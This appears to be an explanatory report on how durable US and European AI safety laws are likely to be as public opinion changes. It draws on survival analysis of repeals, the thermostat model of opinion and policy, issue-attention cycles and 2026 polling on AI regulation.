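# How Durable AI Safety Regulations Are When Public Opinion Turns

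## What AI safety rules exist and what it means for them to last

AI safety regulation consists of the laws, executive orders and official programs through which governments try to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The harms range from a chatbot giving a child dangerous advice to a biological attack or the loss of a power grid. Nearly all of these rules date from 2023 or later, and politicians have already undone some of them. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and Colorado and the European Union both cut back broad AI laws before the heaviest duties took effect. How long the remaining rules last will depend partly on how legislators wrote them, and also on whether the public, the affected companies or the governing party turns against them after enactment.

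### The kinds of measure

Governments and companies have adopted or proposed nine main kinds of AI safety measure:

- Disclosure duties oblige a developer to publish or file information about its models, for instance its plan for preventing catastrophic misuse.
- Incident reporting obliges a developer to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong.
- Outside audits bring in an independent party to check a developer's safety practices.
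- Licensing, or approval before release, bars a developer from launching a model until a government body agrees.
- Liability lets people who suffer harm from an AI system sue the company behind it.
- Bans on particular uses outlaw an application, such as the social scoring of citizens, whatever model runs it.
- Export controls restrict the sale abroad of advanced chips or other AI technology.
- Government testing institutes employ public scientists to probe models for dangerous abilities, usually with the developer's cooperation.
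- Company commitments are safety promises that developers make voluntarily and can withdraw just as freely.

In late 2026, American law on catastrophic AI risk consists mostly of disclosure and reporting requirements, with a little auditing. California and New York passed laws in 2025 for developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models. These developers must write protocols against disasters such as a biological weapons attack or a large-scale hack (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with a law that adds reporting requirements for large developers, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law also requires an annual independent audit, which Edinger highlighted in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) before the governor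 signed it. The auditor checks whether a company complies with its own policies, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

Government approval of AI models before release was still only a proposal in Washington in the fall of 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of certain models. Companies would be able to challenge such a decision in federal court. By mid-September the negotiators had not published any text.

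An executive order of June 2026 only invited companies to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stressed that officials gained no authority to approve or block a launch. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not released it to the public in September. That secrecy affects how long the framework will last, because few people will defend a text they have never seen.

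### What counts as lasting

A law can stay on the books for decades without having any effect, so durability here means how long a rule both stays in force and keeps its practical effect. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on European climate policy, uses a similar definition and distinguishes a policy's means, goals and outcomes. In an audit law, the audit is the means, fewer dangerous practices are the goal, and the outcome is what developers actually do differently. A legislature can keep the audit but lower the goal, or keep both while the law's effect on developers fades.

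There is no fixed minimum lifetime for a durable policy, though the chapter notes that researchers often use one electoral cycle as the threshold. By that standard, it is too early to call any frontier AI law durable. The first state elections since California and New York passed their laws were in November 2026, and the winners have not yet had time to act on those laws.

A policy can also last without being effective. *The Quest for Durability* draws on earlier work on climate law to suggest that some policies may endure because they are too ineffectual for anyone to bother opposing. For example, a disclosure law could last indefinitely if companies can satisfy it by posting a document they would have written anyway. Amending a law doesn't necessarily mean it has failed, either. A rule for a fast-moving technology may have to change often to keep the same effect, so an AI law that legislators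 revise often could be more durable than one they leave unchanged.

Repeal is the most obvious way for a rule to fail, and the easiest to put a date on. Replacement by a weaker law is harder to notice because its sponsors can still say they have regulated AI. Delay looks even more like a technical matter, but every postponement gives opponents more time to seek larger changes. The European Union, for example, postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems without abolishing them.

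Preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides a lower one's laws, is a particular threat to American frontier AI laws because states wrote them. The Senate draft would override state AI laws while creating federal powers that no state has. That could be a net gain for safety if the federal duties lasted, but if a later Congress let them weaken, the state laws would no longer be there as a backup.

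But a law has not failed just because it is threatened with preemption. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states that have them. Six months later, ABC News found no indication that the administration had sued a state or withheld money, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes.

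The other ways a rule can fail leave the text of the law unchanged. A legislature can defund the agency that applies it. This is especially easy with a testing institute, which may consist of little more than a budget and a staff. Officials who have the money can still decline to open investigations or issue fines, and companies soon notice.

A rule can also become outdated while it remains in force, which political scientists call policy drift. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, define it as a substantial change in a policy's effects caused by changed circumstances, without any change in the formal rules. Their examples include a minimum wage that loses value to inflation and an inspectorate that stays the same size while the activity it inspects grows. Drift happens when nobody updates the rule, so it takes less effort than conversion, in which officials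 reinterpret a rule to serve another purpose. They argue that drift is most likely where parties are polarized, where there are many veto points (stages at which one actor can block a change in the law), and where the law doesn't provide for automatic updates.

AI laws look unusually vulnerable to drift. Several define which models they cover by how much computing power was used in training. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less, those models fall outside the law without anyone voting to change it. This could plausibly happen within months, whereas a minimum wage erodes over years.

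### Three ways opinion can turn

The American public in late 2026 is wary of AI and mostly favors rules. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of adults hold that view, and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. It is unclear what would happen to the rules if the public changed its mind, lost interest or began to demand something else.

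An opinion turn is a large shift in public mood against AI, against the rules on it, or toward indifference. Each kind of shift threatens different measures in its own way, so describing them all as "losing public support" hides important distinctions.

If people turn further against AI, after an accident or over lost jobs, strict safety rules will probably benefit, but mild ones will be at risk. Soon after a disaster, a duty to publish a safety plan looks weak, and a company's voluntary promise looks weaker. A testing institute that depends on the companies' cooperation may lose the public's trust along with them. Legislators may then adopt harsher rules, which might not address the danger the old ones covered. In Labow's poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers.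 A legislature in a hurry could respond to the public by passing a jobs law that does nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

Opposition to a rule starts when people blame it for a higher price, a late product or a service that foreigners can use and they cannot. Rules that affect ordinary users are the most vulnerable, especially bans on uses and requirements for approval before release, because people notice when a product is missing. Voters rarely notice reporting duties that fall on a few large developers, so they are unlikely to resent them, though the developers may resent them a good deal. Political scientists call it a backlash when opponents mobilize against a policy and so weaken its supporters and its prospects. A backlash can begin while the bill is still under debate. Opponents usually seek repeal, a weaker replacement or preemption.

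Indifference is easier to underrate than opposition. It concerns salience, or how much people care about an issue at a given time, regardless of which side they take. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritize AI, but still rank it behind inflation and the economy. Someone can tell a pollster that AI needs more rules and never base a vote on it, so a large majority can favor regulation while putting very little pressure on anyone to maintain it.

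The rules that suffer when public attention falls are those that need upkeep. Testing institutes need money every year, audits need someone to read them and act, and export controls need new lists as chips change. Updating a rule takes a coalition, while blocking the update takes much less support and attracts little notice. Voters cannot easily rescue a rule that is drifting out of date. Galvin and Hacker observe that voters seldom lead the fight against drift, since their influence depends on activists and leaders who first draw attention to the problem. Those activists must persuade people that things would have gone better if somebody had updated a rule that few had heard of, which is hard to do. Liability may hold up better when public attention is low, because an injured person with a lawyer can sue without it, but this is a guess until courts have decided more AI cases.

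### How a policy changes the politics around it

Rules can also influence public opinion. In 1935 the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider published a study of the tariff, the tax on imports, and concluded that "new policies create a new politics." Industries that grew up under the tariff's protection needed it to survive, so they became what Schattschneider called "the fighting legions behind the policy." Those it hurt adapted, ran out of means to fight it, or went out of business. After some years the tariff had more supporters and fewer opponents than when it passed.

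The modern name for this is policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on later politics through the groups, habits and beliefs it creates. *The Quest for Durability* follows the political scientist Paul Pierson in describing two ways this happens. The first is through resources and incentives, as when a program pays people or leads them to make investments they would lose if it ended. The second is through interpretation, or what people learn from a policy about who benefits and who bears the burden.

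Self-reinforcing feedback strengthens support for a policy. Social Security, for example, gave retired Americans more money and a reason to regard the program as theirs. They allied with strong interest groups to resist cuts and then to fight for more generous benefits. Self-undermining feedback weakens support for a policy or mobilizes opponents. One policy can produce both. The pensions that the United States paid after the Civil War turned their recipients into a lobby, but they also provoked opponents who saw them as an example of corrupt patronage politics.

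*The Quest for Durability* uses the word "feedback" only for effects of a policy that change the policy itself or make it less likely to change. If the Illinois law leads accountants and engineers to set up AI auditing firms, that effect becomes feedback when the firms lobby state legislators to keep the audit requirement.

Much of the classic research concerns programs that hand out money, so it should be applied to regulation with caution. Pensions give concentrated benefits to people who know they receive them, whereas regulation tends to put concentrated costs on a small group for benefits spread thinly over everyone. *The Quest for Durability* therefore expects regulation to attract more opposition than welfare programs and to be less durable. Frontier AI laws are an extreme case. Stan names three American companies, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, as the holders of the models that the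 Senate bill would cover. The benefit is a catastrophe that does not happen, so people cannot tell when they have received it.

AI laws are too new to show whether they will escape that pattern, since most are under three years old. Researchers who study policy change commonly recommend watching a policy for at least ten years, long enough to see legislators return to it more than once, and drift is also slow to appear. Governments have regulated nuclear power, car safety, food labels, carbon emissions, vaccination and internet providers for long enough that some of the rules have survived hostile majorities and others have fallen. None of these is a close match for AI, which changes faster than any of them, but the survival of AI rules may likewise depend on who pays for them, who notices them and who would lose if they were repealed.

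The choice of cases can still bias the comparison. Research on policy feedback long favored big, successful programs and traced them back to their origins, so it was likely to find that policies last. In climate policy, by contrast, governments from Australia to Spain have scaled back or dismantled measures that once looked secure. A fair test for AI has to include rules that lasted only a short time.

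## How often laws are overturned, and when

Several researchers have avoided that bias by starting with a long list of laws, ballot measures or presidential orders and tracking every item, including those that failed quickly. Outright repeal is rarer than campaign promises suggest, and the risk to a law changes considerably as it ages.

### The arithmetic of survival

The central quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance that a law still in force will be overturned in the next period. A law that Congress repealed in 1995 is therefore excluded from the hazard rate for 1997. Epidemiologists use the same idea to study how long patients live after an operation.

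The survival function, written S(t), is the chance that a law is still in force after t periods. Since a law has to get through every period in turn, S(t) is the product of its chances of getting through each one:

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

Here h₁ is the hazard in the first period, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. The numbers below are invented and describe an imaginary AI law over five two-year legislative terms.

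| Term | Hazard in that term | Chance the law is still in force at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 10% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 68.4% |
| 4 | 10% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 5% | 58.5% |

The law is more likely than not to survive any one term, usually by a wide margin, but it has about a 40% chance of being overturned within ten years. Its prospects improve a lot if it survives the third term, after which it has a 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, chance of lasting the remaining two. Researchers therefore want to know when the risk of being overturned peaks as well as how high it is on average.

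### Close referendums

A survival rate can't show whether passing a law made any difference, because a popular policy might have been adopted a few years later anyway. To address this, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced the history of more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. Each vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which was usually 50%. The paper's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*.

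The method is called a regression discontinuity design. A measure that won 50.5% of the vote probably had much the same kind of supporters and opponents as one that won 49.5%, and bad weather on polling day could have changed which one became law. If measures that narrowly passed look very different decades later from those that narrowly failed, the most likely cause is passage itself.

Freitas-Groff estimated that passing a referendum made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in operation 20, 40 or 100 years later. After a century, nearly 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with nearly 40% of those that had barely failed. If 80% of laws last 100 years and the chance of a law ending is the same every year, that chance is about 0.2% a year. This is a crude average, since a policy in force at the end may have lapsed and returned in between.

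Much of the early change came from policies that had barely failed. Many of them passed within the next few years or decades, and then the catching up slowed. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found similar behavior among supporters of land conservation. Towns where a conservation measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums on the subject.

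Neither Freitas-Groff's ratings of each policy's importance nor official forecasts of its effect on the state budget predicted how long the effect of passage lasted, so triviality does not seem to explain why the old laws survived. A policy's subject and political leaning also made little difference. The effect of passage tended to be less persistent for policies that directly affected more people and for those that received more news coverage before the election season.

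Freitas-Groff's explanation is that attention fades. A referendum campaign gets people to think about a policy for a few months, and then both voters and the politicians who could reverse the result move on. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies create their own support over time, which conflicts with much of the research on policy feedback. Many policies therefore remain law, or fail to become law, for reasons that have little to do with what voters now want. If this is right, a rule can survive for decades even if a majority dislikes it, as long as nobody gives those voters a reason to think about it.

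### Major federal laws

Laws face a harder test in Congress, because legislating is its members' job and its majorities often campaign on undoing the other party's work. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa followed landmark federal laws enacted from 1951 to 2006 and recorded every formal repeal of a provision. As Ragusa explained in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, the risk of repeal rose for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then fell steadily. So a law that has survived one electoral cycle may still face a growing risk of repeal.

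Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress struck out even one of its provisions. This broad definition helps explain the high odds of repeal that Ragusa gave the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, before the 2010 midterm elections. The estimated chance of some repeal in the next Congress was 52% if Republicans won only the House and 59% if they won both chambers. It rose to 69% for the following Congress if they won full control of the government in 2012. Ragusa attributed these estimates mainly to the law's size (1,300 provisions in the model). One early candidate for repeal was a tax-form requirement that some Democrats also wanted to drop.

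Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, used a much stricter standard, counting only major repeals. They searched old newspapers and reference books and found 89 between 1877 and 2012, an average of 1.3 per two-year Congress. Examples include the repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and of several New Deal laws in the 1990s.

These repeals came in bursts. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), Ragusa and Birkhead reported that bursts tend to occur when the majority party is ideologically united and has just returned from a long time out of power. Such a party has many laws it wants to undo and is willing to let its leaders push them through. Each condition strengthens the effect of the other. In their model, a one standard deviation increase in Republican unity raised the probability of repeal by 208%, roughly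 tripling it, when the party took both chambers in 1995 after decades in the minority. Greater unity had no effect for a majority that had already controlled both chambers for a decade.

The subject of a law also mattered. Tax laws were among the most likely to be overturned, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended.

One party's control of the whole government only weakly predicted repeal. After the 2024 elections, Ragusa gave several reasons in *Undoing Past Policies* why even a party with that much power struggles to undo a law. The sponsors of a new bill can adjust its contents and trade favors until they have a majority. A repeal only restores the old policy, so its sponsors have much less to bargain with. Groups that benefit from the law will fight to keep it, and the party that passed it will defend it as part of its brand. Ragusa and Birkhead classified every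 bill introduced in Congress over 60 years and found that repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorizations or spending bills.

Ragusa also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective. Supporters of AI rules would probably find this only partly reassuring.

 A clumsy law can last for decades, but good results may not protect a law from a hostile majority.

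Mayhew, who compiled the list of landmark laws that Ragusa used, later looked at the fiercest campaigns for repeal. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, identified three major ones in domestic policy since 1900, partly from counts of newspaper articles:

- Opponents of Prohibition, the constitutional ban on alcohol, won in 1933, 14 years after the states had ratified it.
- Democrats attacked all or part of the Taft–Hartley Act, a labor law of 1947, in nine party platforms between 1948 and 1980. They never removed their main target, a clause that lets states pass "right-to-work" laws, which labor unions oppose.
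- Republicans campaigned against the Affordable Care Act from 2010 and failed to repeal it in 2017.

The three cases show that a law can outlast a major party's sustained effort to overturn it, but they were chosen for their intensity, so they can't show how often laws are overturned. A surviving law's effect may still vary from place to place, and Mayhew and Yan conclude that an act of Congress "can be just a first draft." In February 2024, ten states were still refusing the health law's expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes.

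### Programs and presidential orders

Berry, Burden and Howell's *After Enactment* (2010) applies the same approach to federal programs, which are smaller than landmark laws. It studies how long programs survive and whether that depends on the politics at the time of enactment and afterward.

Presidents leave most executive orders in place, even though these should be the easiest measures to overturn, since revoking one takes only a signature. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) used survival analysis on orders revoked between 1937 and 2013, and found that how long an order lasted depended on fixed features of the order and on changes in the political climate. In records through 2020, the average order had an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, or a little under 3% a year. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from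 the other party. President Biden's AI order was revoked in less than 15 months, which is unusual by historical standards.

Some of the recorded revocations only removed orders that were still formally in force but had long since stopped having any effect. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. The White House described the orders as "obsolete or inactive."

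An order's effects can also outlast the order itself. In 2015 President Obama recalled certain military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles, from local police forces. The police returned it within six months, and the Defense Department had much of it destroyed. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but soldiers in Michigan had already blown up some of the vehicles in target practice. Presidents revoked 21% of orders that disposed of government property or personnel, compared with 30% of all other orders. An AI disclosure rule may have a little of the same protection, because repealing it doesn't make published documents secret again.

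### How far the numbers carry to AI

Close referendums are an unusual sample. The Illinois frontier AI law, by contrast, passed almost unanimously, and a policy with that much support might well have become law later if the first attempt had failed. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect of passage after 100 years was about 25% smaller for policies with more than 55% support, because they were more likely to pass later if they failed at first. This means that passage on a particular date matters somewhat less for a popular law, not that the law is more likely to be repealed. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums, but had too few cases on any one subject to tell whether subjects such as pollution rules behave differently.

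A more serious problem is that a law can be weakened while it stays on the books. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on executive orders, reports that presidents later altered 50% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, and some orders fall into more than one group. Counting only revocations would miss nearly two in five of the altered orders. But not every amendment weakens an order, and most of these amendments made fairly small changes.

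Statutes can lose their force in the same way. After failing to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, Republicans in Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to $0. A legislature could weaken an AI law similarly by keeping an audit requirement but removing the fine for violating it. Freitas-Groff's method would probably miss such a change, since it counts a policy as in place if some version of it is. A postponement like the European Union's would not appear as a repeal in Ragusa's data either.

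AI rules are also easy to adjust. A legislature can raise the computing threshold, lower the fine or push back the starting date. A yes-or-no question, such as whether to allow the death penalty, leaves less room to bargain. Freitas-Groff found suggestive evidence that negotiable policies persist less. With taxes and congressional legislation, a proposal that failed often passed later in a weaker form, so the original vote made less difference in the end. This has already happened in California, where Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed a disclosure law in 2025.

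If old laws survive because people forget about them, AI laws are less likely to survive that way while AI is in the news every day and Americans increasingly want Congress to prioritize it. On the other hand, frontier AI laws directly bind only a few companies, and policies that affected fewer people persisted more. It is hard to say which of these matters more. People could forget about a duty to file safety reports even while they pay attention to AI, but they probably wouldn't forget about a ban on a popular product.

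State AI laws also face the risk of federal preemption, which the data on Congress repealing its own statutes don't capture. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state legislature has a 5% chance of repealing its AI law in a given term and Congress has a 15% chance of overriding it. If the two risks are independent, the law's chance of surviving the term is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%. A state law can therefore be short-lived even if its own legislature is very unlikely to repeal it.

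A reasonable first guess is that the chance of a state's own legislature repealing an AI safety law is between 0.2% a year, the rate implied by the referendums, and nearly 3% a year, the rate for executive orders. It is probably toward the upper end while AI stays prominent. The chance of a significant amendment must be much higher.

The timing of repeals is even less certain than their frequency. If the risk peaks ten years after enactment, as Ragusa found, California's and New York's 2025 laws would be most vulnerable around 2035. But the early cuts to the Colorado and EU laws suggest that the risk for AI rules may peak much sooner. Even a frontier AI law that remains intact in 2035 will have been written for models ten years out of date, a weakness that repeal counts don't measure.

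## How public opinion shifts and when lawmakers follow it

Public demand for new AI rules could fall because voters come to dislike regulation or because they decide they now have enough of it. Polls on whether the government should do more would show a drop in either case, but only dislike threatens the rules already in force. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed a model that helps to distinguish the two.

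### The thermostat model

People who feel cold turn up the heating and leave it alone once the room is warm enough. Wlezien argued that the public treats policy in much the same way. The model's central quantity is the public's relative preference, R:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of a policy that the public wants, and P is the amount it has. People want more of the policy when R is positive, want less when R is negative, and are satisfied when R is zero.

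Few people have an exact figure in mind for the defense budget, let alone for the strictness of an AI audit, so pollsters rarely try to measure P*. They ask whether the government is doing too much, too little or about the right amount, and the answers give a rough measure of R. Wlezien collected such answers on defense and five social programs from annual surveys between 1973 and 1991. For each program, Wlezien subtracted the share of people who said "too much" from the share who said "too little", then compared the result with the money Congress had appropriated. Support for more spending fell when Congress raised spending and rose when Congress cut it. The amount people wanted also changed, and for defense Wlezien tracked it through Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union.

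A second equation covers the lawmakers' side. Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, write it as follows, apart from a term for random error:

ΔPₜ = c + g₁Rₜ₋₁ + g₂Gₜ₋₁

Here ΔPₜ is the change in policy in period t, and c is a constant. Rₜ₋₁ is the public's relative preference one period earlier, and Gₜ₋₁ is the party in government at that time. The coefficient g₁ measures how closely policy follows opinion between elections, and g₂ measures how much difference the governing party makes. A large g₁ doesn't prove that politicians respond to public opinion, since the same event could have influenced both politicians and voters.

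As an invented example, suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 100 and the public always wants 60. Each term, lawmakers close half of the gap between the current rules and what the public wants, so g₁ is 0.5, and the constant is zero. A governing party that favors AI rules adds another 5 points, and one that opposes them subtracts 5.

| Term | Governing party | Strictness of the rules (P) | Demand for more (R) | Change by the next term |
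|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opposes AI rules | 30 | 30 | +10 |
| 2 | Favors AI rules | 40 | 20 | +15 |
| 3 | Favors AI rules | 55 | 5 | +7.5 |
| 4 | Opposes AI rules | 62.5 | −2.5 | −6.25 |

Demand for more rules falls from 30 to 5 in the first three terms, even though everyone's ideal level of regulation stays the same. It falls because the public is getting the rules it asked for, so the fall is no reason to expect a repeal. In the fourth term the rules are slightly stricter than people want, and lawmakers cut them back by 6.25 points. The change of party accounts for 5 of those points, and public opinion for only 1.25. After the cut, the rules are again less strict than the public wants, by 3.75 points.

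If Congress passed a serious AI law, the share of Americans who want more regulation would probably drop, and opponents could present the drop as a backlash. A better sign of backlash would be a rise in the share who say the government is doing too much.

### When the thermostat fails

People can only react to a policy they have noticed. In Wlezien and Soroka's account, policy affects the public's preference for more or less of it in proportion to the issue's salience, so there may be no reaction on very obscure issues. Earlier work on the United States, Britain and Canada found that opinion and policy moved together on salient issues but not on others.

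Federalism also weakens the response, because voters find it harder to tell which government has done what. American AI policy is an example of this confusion, with states passing laws while the White House threatens to sue them. The model held up well when Wlezien and Soroka tested it on total government spending in 17 countries, although political institutions affected how strongly opinion and policy responded to each other.

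They also expected governments to follow opinion more reliably between elections where the legislature is independent of the executive, as in the United States. A British cabinet usually controls Parliament, so voters may have to wait for an election. *Policy accommodation versus electoral turnover* found this pattern in Britain from 1945 to 2015. Its measure of the public mood drew on 287 survey questions that pollsters had asked 2,087 times. The mood moved in the opposite direction to policy, as the thermostat model predicts. Policy responded to which party was in power but not directly to the mood, so a shift in opinion changed policy only by helping to change the government, which could be very slow.

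Most people also probably don't follow policy closely enough to react to it. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, argue that they don't need to. Most voters know the president's party and roughly what each party stands for, and they infer the direction of policy from that. Atkinson and colleagues call this the implied thermostat. The Affordable Care Act, for example, built on ideas from a conservative think tank and a Republican governor, but the public saw it as a liberal law because a Democratic president championed it.

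*Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which voters sit on a left–right scale from 0 to 100, with Democratic policy at 30 and Republican policy at 70. A third of voters are to the left of both parties and always want the government to do more, and another third are to the right of both and always want it to do less. The moderates in between want less under a Democratic president and more under a Republican one. When a Republican replaces a Democrat, the share who want more government therefore rises from 33% to 67%, although nobody has changed their mind.

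That swing comes entirely from the moderates. If polarization reduced them to a tenth of the electorate and the rest split evenly between left and right, the share would move only from 45% to 55%. The implied thermostat thus works only when the parties disagree and many voters fall between them.

On issues like national parks or the space program, the parties rarely take consistent opposing sides, so a change of president gives voters no signal. Attitudes to race, women's equality and gay rights instead moved in one direction for decades, as people changed their minds and younger generations replaced older ones. Still, Atkinson and colleagues found that the party-based model explained most of the opinion trends they studied.

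AI currently looks more like a nonpartisan issue. Most supporters of both parties want more regulation, and in Labow's poll 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. If the parties took firm opposing sides, the implied thermostat would apply, and a president known for favoring AI rules could reduce public demand for them without signing any.

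### How attention rises and falls

Opinion on a rule can stay the same while people stop thinking about it. In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described a common pattern in public concern about domestic problems, using the environment as the main example. Downs called it the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

- The problem exists and may already be severe, but only experts and interest groups are worried.
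- Dramatic events alarm the public, and many people are confident that a determined government can fix the problem.
- People realize how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from whatever is causing the problem.
- They become discouraged or bored, and a newer issue takes over.
- Concern settles at a lower level with occasional revivals, while the agencies and programs from the period of alarm carry on.

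American attention to AI rose steeply in 2026. Navigator Research, a progressive polling organization, asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Only 7% picked AI in December 2025. The share was 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise for any issue in the poll. AI was then level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation and the cost of living, at 61%. This looks like the stage of alarm, and a share that almost doubled in two months could also fall quickly.

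Governments tend to create and reorganize agencies when public concern peaks or just afterward. This suggests that AI safety advocates may have only a few years in which it is easy to set up a testing institute or an audit system.

Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit many other people, and are no longer exciting. AI only partly fits this description. Most people have not suffered serious harm from it and many find it useful, but new models keep making news. Attention to AI might therefore last longer than usual, or fade and return several times.

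### What Americans say about AI

Polls on AI give quite different numbers depending on the question and the sample. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that half of the voters in one survey thought AI was moving too fast, well below the 64% of adults in Labow's poll. Neither question was about regulation. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) presents the closest thing to a measure of R, a University of Southern California survey in which 76% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

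| Source | Date and sample | Subject of the question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millman | October 2026, 2,980 people | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 68% |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| Labow | September 24–28, 2026, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |

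The party gaps range from 13 to 22 points, but every question drew a majority in each party. AI rules are therefore less exposed to a change of government than a law that only one party's voters support. Navigator Research's figure for the whole public was six points higher than in December 2025. The polls can't show whether the rise was a thermostatic reaction to a president who was trying to block state AI laws or came from growing fear of AI.

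Using AI doesn't seem to turn people against regulating it. In Millman's figures, 73% of daily users said the government was doing too little, compared with 76% of people who never used AI. Navigator Research found that 57% of people who love the technology still wanted more regulation. But these users have barely felt the effects of any safety rule, and their answers might change if a law delayed a product they wanted.

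Age made little difference either. In the same survey, 74% of Gen Z and millennials and 79% of older people thought the government was doing too little on AI. Generational replacement, which helped drive the long trends on race and gay rights, would hardly change demand for AI rules if young people kept their current views.

Support is also very high for some specific measures. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But respondents were much more worried about people using AI to do harm, so laws against misuse may be easier to defend than laws against an AI system escaping human control, even where the same audit covers both.

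Americans don't want companies or politicians to oversee AI alone. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate it, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 60% were uncomfortable with AI being part of medical tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). Many accepted AI for particular jobs if a human reviewed its work, which suggests that they want conditions on its use more than outright bans.

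### What people choose when goals conflict

People can easily tell a pollster that AI needs regulation, because the question doesn't mention any drawbacks a rule might have. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, and made them choose between different kinds of rules.

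The researchers ran a conjoint experiment. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a proposal's chance of being preferred.

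Safety mattered most. A proposal was about 12 percentage points more likely to win if it aimed at safety instead of innovation (roughly 56% against 44%). The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. People favored safety most strongly in Britain, Germany and the United States and less so in India. In China the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

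Left–right ideology didn't affect how people weighed AI safety against innovation. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favored safety more strongly, so this preference could weaken if the technology came to seem familiar and harmless. People with high incomes, degrees and managerial or professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than everyone else did. Many lawmakers belong to that group, which may be one reason policy lags behind opinion.

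Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that rules focused on safety and run by governments are more likely to last. The experiment offers only limited support for this, because it measured preferences at one moment and did not follow any law over time. Freitas-Groff's referendum data also suggest that many laws survive regardless of what voters currently prefer. A lead of 56% to 44% is modest, and opponents of a rule would try to describe its costs more vividly than the word "innovation" does.

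In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked a question that came closer to a real trade-off. It found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Still, a respondent gives up nothing by accepting slower development in general.

The experiment did not mention falling behind China either. In Labow's poll, Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to keeping AI under human control and to promoting innovation, but they disagreed more about competition with other countries. An argument about losing to China might therefore weaken regulation by dividing the parties, even if it changed average support only slightly.

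### Data centers and the move from opinion to votes

For many voters, AI became a political issue when a company wanted to build a data center near their homes. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their local area, and 48% were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), this opposition had helped shape key midterm races by November.

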